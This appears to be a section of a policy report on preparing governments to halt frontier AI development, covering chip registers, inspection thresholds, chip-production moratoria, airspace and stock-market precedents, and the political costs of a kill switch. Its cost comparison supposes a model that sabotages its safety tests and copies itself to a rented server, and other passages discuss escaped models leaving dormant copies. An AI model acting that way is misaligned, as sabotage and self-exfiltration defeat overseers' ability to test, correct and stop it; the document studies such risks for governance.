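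### Who gets the power

Collecting information can easily turn into control. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* reports that the proposal for customer checks would also let Commerce block certain customers from using cloud services, or set conditions, if it thought they might use them for malicious hacking. That may be justified for hackers, but a government that can see who rents chips and cut them off could use the same system against a critic. A federal judge has found that the Trump administration used a law meant for supply chain security to punish Anthropic for its criticism.

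Nobody knows how a court would treat a cloud company's list of who rented which chips. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in *Carpenter v. United States* that people keep a right to privacy in records that a company holds about them. The Supreme Court agreed in 2018 for phone location records, but left in place a 1976 ruling that bank customers have no such protection for their bank records. A law that creates a list of chip renters should therefore say when officials need a warrant to see it.

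*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that monitoring without enough restraint could centralize power and hinder innovation. If the monitoring equipment can also shut chips down, it proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A simpler protection is to have separate institutions handle monitoring and enforcement. The IAEA, for example, detects violations and reports them to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. A register and meters can work this way, but a chip that stops without a license cannot, because whoever issues the licenses can shut the chip down by withholding one. Licenses therefore carry a greater risk of abuse than inspections, even if they cost less to run.

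### The size at which ordinary users notice

| Reporting threshold (H100s) | Hardware price | Smallest owners it would typically reach |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3 billion | The largest AI and cloud companies |
| 10,000 | $300 million | Smaller cloud companies, national research centers |
| 1,000 | $30 million | AI startups, the largest university clusters |
| 100 | $3 million | Universities, hospitals, engineering firms |
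| 16 | $500,000 | Small companies, single research groups |
| Less than 1 | Under $30,000 | People with gaming computers |

A register would start to burden organizations outside the AI industry at a threshold somewhere between 100 and 1,000 chips. Princeton University, for example, bought 300 H100s for its researchers. Only a much lower threshold would affect households. A high-end gaming card has about a fifth of the computing power of an H100, so it would take around 80 of them in one place to reach even the 16-chip threshold.

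Inspecting the code and data that clusters process would affect ordinary users immediately, even at a threshold of 100,000 chips, because the largest clusters run the chatbots that most people use. A high threshold protects only the hardware that users own.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only cases where thousands of chips run for months. Below that scale, inspectors would need to intrude on smaller clusters and consumer hardware, and sampling methods might confuse small violations with statistical noise. The paper suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical.

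ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, objects to any computing threshold. It argues that such thresholds are a poor guide to danger and could burden open-source projects, and it proposes basing reporting on performance instead. Performance is closer to what matters, but measuring it requires running the model, which reveals more than counting chips does and is possible only after some training. The burden on open-source projects depends on where the threshold is set. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, more than a hobbyist could spend. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.4 million. University groups routinely do runs of 10^22 FLOP, which cost $14,000 and are where the permit rules in MIRI's draft treaty would begin.

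Barnett and colleagues admit that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures, if it were possible at all, so overseeing a few large sites early could mean less intrusion later. They hope to leave consumer computers alone unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little computing power.

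The reply is convincing about open-weight models, since a government that wanted to stop one after release would have to search private machines. But monitoring a few large sites wouldn't be enough if better algorithms made smaller ones dangerous. Early monitoring prevents later intrusion only if somebody acts on what it finds, and if the switch stays unused for years, people may end up with both the monitoring and the intrusion. Fixed thresholds also tend to cover more activity over time. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s, and inflation has cut the real value of that threshold by more than 80 percent. A fixed threshold for chips would cover more people as hardware became cheaper. If the law set a minimum size for monitored clusters and required a new vote to lower it, Congress would at least have to decide openly before extending inspections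 to universities.

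## Halting with little preparation

Running monitors for years before anyone needs them is expensive, so a government might prefer to wait for an emergency and improvise. The case for waiting is fairly strong. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and each can switch off its own clusters. Most would probably agree to do so after a frightening enough incident. Nobody has to check what a chip is computing if it is off, and governments could install the tools for a longer halt while the chips were idle.

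### Inspectors before equipment

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that even a selective halt could work without new technology. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Much of this material already exists, because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could pick out the jobs that use the most computation and ask what each one is for. They could then enforce specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. According to the commentary, this approach should remain effective for many years, long enough to develop better methods.

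The obvious objection is that each country would give its companies' secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, bribed insiders and hacking. That is partly true, but a president would much more readily tolerate some theft than invite Chinese officials to read OpenAI's code. The domestic half of the plan looks more realistic at short notice. Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators, and a government could put its own inspectors into a few American companies within weeks.

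To find hidden projects, the plan relies on chip makers' production and sales records, so record-keeping is one part that cannot wait.

### "Last-minute Wake-up"

MIRI's plan for governments that prepare too late still requires the machinery of a pause, but postpones most of it. Barnett and colleagues call the plan "Last-minute Wake-up" and intend it for a world in which leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. Authorities would first deal with the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of chips and strictly limit training. They would also ban research that makes algorithms more efficient, restrict the release of the most capable models, and control inference if existing models were dangerous.

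The emergency measures start with tracing an escaped model and shutting down its hardware. Tools that recognize AI-written text might help find it, and a publicity campaign could ask people not to cooperate with it. Two of the measures Barnett and colleagues suggest require work beforehand: searching for security holes on a large scale before a model can exploit them, and building fail-safes into stock markets, power grids and supply chains so that one failure doesn't set off others.

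*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents from cases where a model works against its operators. In an accident, several AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people could intervene. An automatic breaker can stop that by disconnecting them from each other, but somebody has to install it in advance. A hostile model calls for deliberate steps, from isolating networks to switching off power stations. It may leave dormant copies on other machines, so officials have to eliminate the threat before lifting the restrictions, or the emergency could begin again.

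An improvised shutdown also depends on conditions that may not hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a shutdown works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the machines responsible, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. A model confined to one company's servers probably meets these conditions, but one that helps run hospitals in ten countries may not.

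### Closing the chip factories

MIRI's "Chip Production Moratorium" would avoid most of the verification problem by stopping only the production of new AI chips. The few dozen advanced factories that make these chips are expensive, large and fragile. Rival governments could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had closed, without reading anyone's code or finding chips already sold. Barnett and colleagues suggest one country might even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. They think a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any control of existing chips, if the world has not yet built the hardware that dangerous AI requires.

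The world may already have enough chips to build a dangerous AI system. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them could work together at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform 10^27 FLOP, the earlier guess at the computation such a system needs, in about six days. Even if that guess were a hundred times too low, the chips would need only about 19 months.

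Existing chips would wear out, but better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. Suppose nine-tenths of the chips failed over five years, while the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year. The remaining tenth could then do 24 times as much as the whole stock can today. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a shortage of chips would also slow research. Even so, a moratorium meant to last decades would likely need limits on research as well.

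The factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and other computers. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers it feasible to let that production continue while checking that no AI chips are made. But satellite images can't show which chips a working factory is making, so governments would need inspectors inside. Outsiders could easily verify a complete shutdown, but that would also stop the production of new phones.

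A moratorium would do nothing on the first day of an emergency. It would help later by keeping the stock of AI chips from growing, which in early 2026 was increasing by about 1.8 million H100-equivalents a month. Governments would have to start it without much warning because, as Barnett warns, states that expect a ban may stockpile chips.

### The grounding of September 11

On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared US airspace in a few hours. According to the 9/11 Commission, a manager at the agency's command center asked headquarters whether to stop all takeoffs nationwide. The command center gave the order at 9:25 a.m., while executives were still discussing it. At 9:42 the center learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered all of the roughly 4,500 aircraft in the air to land at the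 nearest airport.

*Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), from the US National Archives, says the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m. AIN, an aviation publication, says the last airliner landed later, at 2:07 p.m. (*Shutdown national airspace system was organized mayhem*, 2007). Flights resumed gradually, starting two days later.

The 9/11 Commission described the defense of US airspace that morning as improvised, because the existing hijacking procedures did not fit the attack. But the people improvising already had 22 regional control centers, radio contact with pilots, and a rule that aircraft above 10,000 feet must transmit a signal identifying themselves. Governments had set these up to manage ordinary air traffic. The FAA also, in effect, carried out a 1971 plan for clearing the skies in a defense emergency, without invoking it by name, according to AIN's *Shutdown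 of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001). Officials had not publicly acknowledged any field test of such plans since 1962.

On September 11, 2001, air traffic control worked very well for pilots who wanted to comply. But the hijackers turned off the identifying signal on three of their four planes, and one of those flew toward Washington for 36 minutes without controllers detecting it. A chip register would similarly let officials reach thousands of cooperative owners in a morning but would not show them an undeclared cluster.

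Planes also have to land within hours because they run out of fuel, whereas a data center can run for years. For AI, the equivalent of the control centers mostly doesn't exist yet. Governments might build it if they wanted it for other purposes, such as slowing or steering AI development, which Barnett argues takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it.

### Trading halts since 1987

Stock exchanges, by contrast, now write their rules for halting trading in advance. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent while the New York Stock Exchange stayed open. Hong Kong's exchange improvised a closure for the rest of that week, and its main index fell by a third on the day it reopened. American exchanges adopted automatic halts, called circuit breakers, in 1988.

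The first version worked badly. It set the triggers in points, so as the index rose, smaller percentage falls were enough to stop trading. Raising the triggers in 1997 did not fully correct this. The rules first halted trading that October, after a fall of only 4.5 percent, and later closed the market for the day. The industry decided that the triggers were too low and might have added to the selling. After several revisions, the rules now stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

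These rules stopped trading four times in March 2020, once just a second after the market opened. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), more than 9,000 stocks stopped promptly each time, and every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The group, made up of exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were judging their own system, but the stopping and reopening times are hard to dispute. The exchanges' data systems also test the procedure four times a year.

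On its first day, a halt on AI would look more like the grounding of flights in 2001 than a stock-market circuit breaker, with officials telephoning a few large companies and asking them to stop everything. Circuit breakers are a better guide to what should be written in advance, especially the rules for restarting. They are a poor guide to what should trigger a halt, because nobody has a measure of an AI model's danger comparable to a stock index, which exchanges can recalculate every second. A threshold in FLOP also goes out of date, as the circuit-breaker threshold set in index points did. Neither precedent shows how to keep a halt going for a year.

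### One emergency at three levels of preparation

Suppose an American laboratory finds that an unfinished model has been sabotaging its safety tests and has copied itself to a rented server. The president decides that day to stop all frontier training. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The world has 31 million H100-equivalents. The five largest owners have 22 million, half of them serving users, and they obey the order.
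- Of the other 9 million, about 4 million would be on an American register if one existed.
- Users lose $2 for every hour that a chip serving them is off. The costs count only the five largest owners' chips.
- With no preparation, services stay off for six months and return evenly over the next six. With a register, a standby authority and restart plans already on file, they return evenly over three months.
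- In a full regime, services continue, but false alarms keep 2 percent of the chips that run them switched off.

| | No preparation | Register and standby authority | Full regime in the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day | Perhaps 11 million chips are off | 22 million are off | Declared training has stopped in both countries |
| After a month | 22 million are off | 26 million are off or only serving users | Inspectors have visited the largest sites |
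| After a year | Services are back; training is still stopped if the order survived in court | Training is still stopped at registered American sites | Training is still stopped in both countries, under a lower limit |
| Still uncertain | What the other 9 million chips are doing | What 5 million chips are doing, mostly abroad | Whether anyone is using hidden chips, perhaps several hundred thousand |
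| Cost to users, first month | $16 billion | $13 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Cost to users, first year | $144 billion | $24 billion | $4 billion |

The register hardly helps users in the first month. It saves them money later, because inspectors know where to go and can start separating groups of servers, so that the chips can run models but not train large ones. The three-month estimate for restoring services is a guess. If it took six months, users would lose $48 billion, which is still a third of what they would lose with no preparation.

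Keeping a register at the 86 large sites that Epoch AI tracks would cost about $34 million a year on the earlier estimate. Even at ten times that cost, these savings to users would justify the register if the chance of such an emergency were 1 in 350 each year. A full regime would cost roughly $4.5 billion a year for inspectors and for monitors that slow the five owners' chips by 1 percent. It would save users another $20 billion in an emergency, so on this measure alone, the yearly chance of one would have to be above one in five to justify the regime.

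That sum doesn't include the full regime's main benefit, which is that China stops too. With no preparation, a tenth of the 9 million chips outside the order could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month. The halt itself doesn't deal with the copy on the rented server at any of the three levels, because a few chips are enough to run a finished model, so officials would still have to trace the copy.

### Why an improvised halt may not last

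Large companies can obey quickly, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models within hours in June 2026, but a blunt halt gets harder to defend every week. Flights stopped for only two days in 2001, and within two weeks Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, although much of their loss came from passengers who were afraid to fly. In the unprepared case, users would lose about $0.5 billion a day for six months. Some of those users would be hospitals, and the pressure to make exceptions would start on the first morning. Each exception would put chips back into use before anyone could check what they were running.

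Exceptions would also make the halt harder for other countries to confirm. Rivals can verify a total shutdown, but Barnett treats it as a last resort because it gives up the economic benefits of running existing models. Once services return without workload checks, China would have to trust Washington that no training had resumed. Washington also couldn't prove that it had deleted the dangerous model, since nobody can verify that a government has kept no copy. Chinese leaders who doubted either promise would have a reason to continue their own AI development.

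Officials may also hesitate to give the order. Sliney knew roughly what his order would do in 2001: thousands of planes would land and passengers would be stranded. A president who cut the power to 22 million chips would not know which hospitals, power companies or payment systems depended on them. Gruetzemacher argues that decision makers are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and so counts backup for food, medicine and electricity as preparation for an AI emergency. A drill would be a cheaper start. A cloud company could warn its customers, switch off one large cluster for a day and record what failed.

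## Which political costs come with the switch and which with a pause

A one-day drill at one large cluster would annoy some customers, but a government could run it without deciding to halt anything. The objection's third premise is that the political costs of a pause come mainly from its machinery, including drills like this one. If so, a government that builds a switch takes on most of those costs at the start. Separating the costs and asking when each one arises can test the premise.

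### When each cost falls

| Cost | When the switch is built | When it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone products, revenue and growth | Almost none directly | Nearly all of it |
| Fear of losing to rivals | Small | Large |
| Burdens on firms | Reports and inspections, every year | Idle chips, broken contracts |
| New state powers | The legislature grants them | Officials exercise them |
| Concessions of sovereignty | None for a national switch, foreign inspectors for an international one | Foreign limits on a country's own AI, and a foreign say in when it resumes |

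The largest loss from a pause is probably the forgone benefits, which may include saved lives. A switch that nobody uses delays none of these benefits. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that about 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, and that safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, also assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts only people alive today or future generations too. Carlsmith thinks a halt could easily achieve that for a few years, though perhaps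 not for decades.

Firms pay for monitoring from the start, but the earlier estimate of that cost is only about $7 million a year for a site with $3 billion of hardware.

Premise 3 is strongest on state powers, because a legislature has to grant them when it builds the switch, and someone who distrusts the government has almost as much reason to oppose a dormant power as an active one. Carlsmith worries less about this within one country, because a regulator can stop a company's AI without controlling any AI itself, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. There is no neutral regulator between countries, so restraint tends to push AI development into one joint project or under one dominant power. MIRI considers that risk relatively low if countries build the switch together, and more severe if one of them already has a decisive lead. If MIRI is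 right, governments that build the switch early run less risk of concentrating power.

One of the hardest concessions, sharing technical secrets, comes after the switch has been built and used. Most plans for a halt would let developers resume once their work is safe enough, and somebody has to approve that. An international body could not judge an American project without studying its methods, and American officials would assume that the body's Chinese staff were passing those methods on to Beijing. Carlsmith expects sharing such secrets to be "a hard sell", especially for the country in the lead. A switch that can only stop development postpones the problem, but governments may be less willing to agree to a halt with no way to end it.

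Governments may have to make other concessions years before any halt. For example, Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centers where a rival could attack them if the agreement broke down.

### Britain refuses the switch and takes some of the machinery

The British government had to take a position on some of these costs after members of both houses of Parliament proposed an emergency power to switch off AI. One version, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or the AI systems running in them. On September 11, 2026, the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain "would not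 prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

The Cabinet Office's reason concerns the switch's usefulness, not its political cost. It is a good reason not to rely on a British switch to stop American or Chinese development, but a weaker reply to Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, whose text covers data centers in Britain. If a dangerous agent were running in one of them, the switch would at least let a minister close the building.

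The government had also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence, but left open the possibility of narrower security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Some of those measures would need much of the same machinery as a switch. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of October 12, Narayan (2026) announced work on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The government was also considering how companies might report near misses, and would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify claims about AI development. Days later it proposed a clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

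By November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was asking for an international agreement under which people could tell when AI was going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government had also budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

British ministers more or less accepted the inspections and resisted the dormant clause, even though the clause would take no effort to maintain. This suggests that monitoring can be easier to accept than the power to stop. However, it is only one case, and Britain is unusual because most of the companies it would inspect are foreign.

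### Opponents can look ahead

The best argument that a switch brings the same political problems as a pause is that people react to what they expect. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, ran into this difficulty when he testified to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee. "Branding is hard," he said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He told the committee that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, and that governments should build one even though the political will for strict limits does not exist yet.

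But Bourgon also explained that the list of components came from MIRI's work on a model international agreement to prevent superintelligence. After drafting it, MIRI began listing what governments would need to verify and enforce the agreement. A legislator who opposes the agreement and reads the list would reasonably treat a vote on the switch as the first vote on the halt.

Investors can also anticipate a halt. If they see a 2 percent chance each year that one permanently wipes out the value of an AI data center, they will want roughly 2 percentage points more return each year to compensate. On $3 billion of hardware, that is $60 million a year, more than eight times the cost of the inspectors. The real figure should be lower, because a short halt would do much less damage, but the expectation of a halt could still easily cost a company more than the monitoring does. The objection's conclusion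 would then be partly right, because the cost would arrive early, but its third premise would be wrong, because the cost would come from stopping rather than from the machinery.

Investors should count only the risk that the switch adds, though. The US government had no purpose-built switch when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A month later, NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* carried a law firm's advice to businesses on managing such shutdowns. If investors already saw a 1.5 percent yearly chance of an improvised halt, a law that raised the chance of a halt to 2 percent would add only $15 million a year to the cost of the example site.

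A prepared halt should also do less harm. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation, but that preparation could make the slowdown more effective and less costly. In the earlier comparison, users lost $144 billion in the first year of an unprepared halt and $24 billion if a register, a legal power and restart plans were in place. Users' expected losses would therefore rise only if preparation made a halt more than six times as likely.

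### What rivals need to believe

A critic can also argue that rival countries will ask for the same guarantees for a switch as for a pause. China would want proof that an American switch worked on American companies, and inspectors would need the same access to provide that proof whether or not anyone had ordered a halt.

How much proof each side needs depends on what it stands to lose. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

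Suppose a government assigns a value of 0 to extinction, 100 to a world it leads, 50 to a world its rival leads, and 75 to the world that results if both hold back. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average value of each outcome to that government.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Government rushes | 50 | 35 |

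On these values, the government should hold back if it sees at least a 46 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If it valued a world led by its rival at only 20, with the other values unchanged, it would need to see about a 55 percent chance. Verification can supply that confidence, so machinery that adds political difficulty at the start reduces the fear of losing to rivals later. Verification would not help with a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary. Carlsmith points out that such a leader would rush whatever the other side did, and might not even want an agreement that slowed everyone down.

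The guarantees can also be weaker while the switch is being built than during a halt. If inspectors discover a hidden Chinese cluster while the switch is being built, the United States has not stopped anything and still has its lead. During a halt, the same discovery could come too late. Governments could therefore start with inspections they would consider too weak for a halt, and improve them.

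### Agreeing on an option

People who disagree about a pause have endorsed building the capacity for one, or something close to it. MIRI wants a halt, while Carlsmith supports "building the brakes" but thinks an international halt could do more harm than good, for instance by ceding ground to authoritarian states. Jack Clark, whose company is racing to build frontier AI, complained that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" (quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office).

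In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and they want to avoid overregulating it in the short term. But they argue that governments need years to build the capacity to regulate, so optimists and pessimists should agree to start building it now. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and the burden on AI companies to be negligible.

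Their recommendations include reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better security for model parameters. All of these appear in some form on MIRI's list of 35 measures, and governments have other reasons to want them. Stronger security protects models from foreign spies whether or not anyone pauses, and chip tracking helps enforce export controls.

Agreement weakens as more measures are added. Someone can support "an option" and still oppose the measures that would make a worldwide halt possible. Winter and Bullock's estimate of negligible burdens is plausible for reports and testing, but not for foreign inspectors or chips that stop working without a license.

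### A switch that nobody wants to use

Leaving the switch unused postpones the largest costs until someone has to order a shutdown, and they then fall on that person. Vermeer's point that the costs of a shutdown discourage people from using a kill switch applies to officials too. Hall reports Mark Nitzberg as saying that somebody would have to decide when to pull the lever, perhaps without all the information. The official who gives the order would also get little credit, because the public would see the closed services but not the disaster the halt prevented.

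Governments have left other powers of this kind unused. The European Union can fine eurozone countries that run excessive deficits, but in the first 25 years of those rules it never did. When Spain and Portugal became liable for fines in 2016, it set them at zero. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers issue emergency regulations that prohibit activities or confiscate property, which might even be enough to close a data center. Ministers did not use those powers during the coronavirus pandemic and asked Parliament for a new law instead. Both examples show that legislators can agree on a strong power in advance, but their agreement may be a poor guide to whether anyone will use it.

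If officials postpone the decision, the halt may turn out to be unnecessary, and they should know more about the danger by then. But stopping becomes more expensive in the meantime. In the earlier example, users lost $16 billion in the first month of an unprepared halt. If the number of chips serving them grew 2.6-fold a year and the value of an hour on each chip halved over two years, the first month of a halt two years later would cost them $54 billion. More hospitals and companies would also depend on the services.

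A legislature could reduce the reluctance by making a stop the default. Carlsmith favors domestic rules that bar a company from taking a potentially dangerous step until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. A training run would then stop if officials did nothing, and continuing it would take a decision. But the delays would start costing companies money as soon as the law took effect, and their lobbyists could fairly describe the law as a pause that is lifted only as each step is certified.
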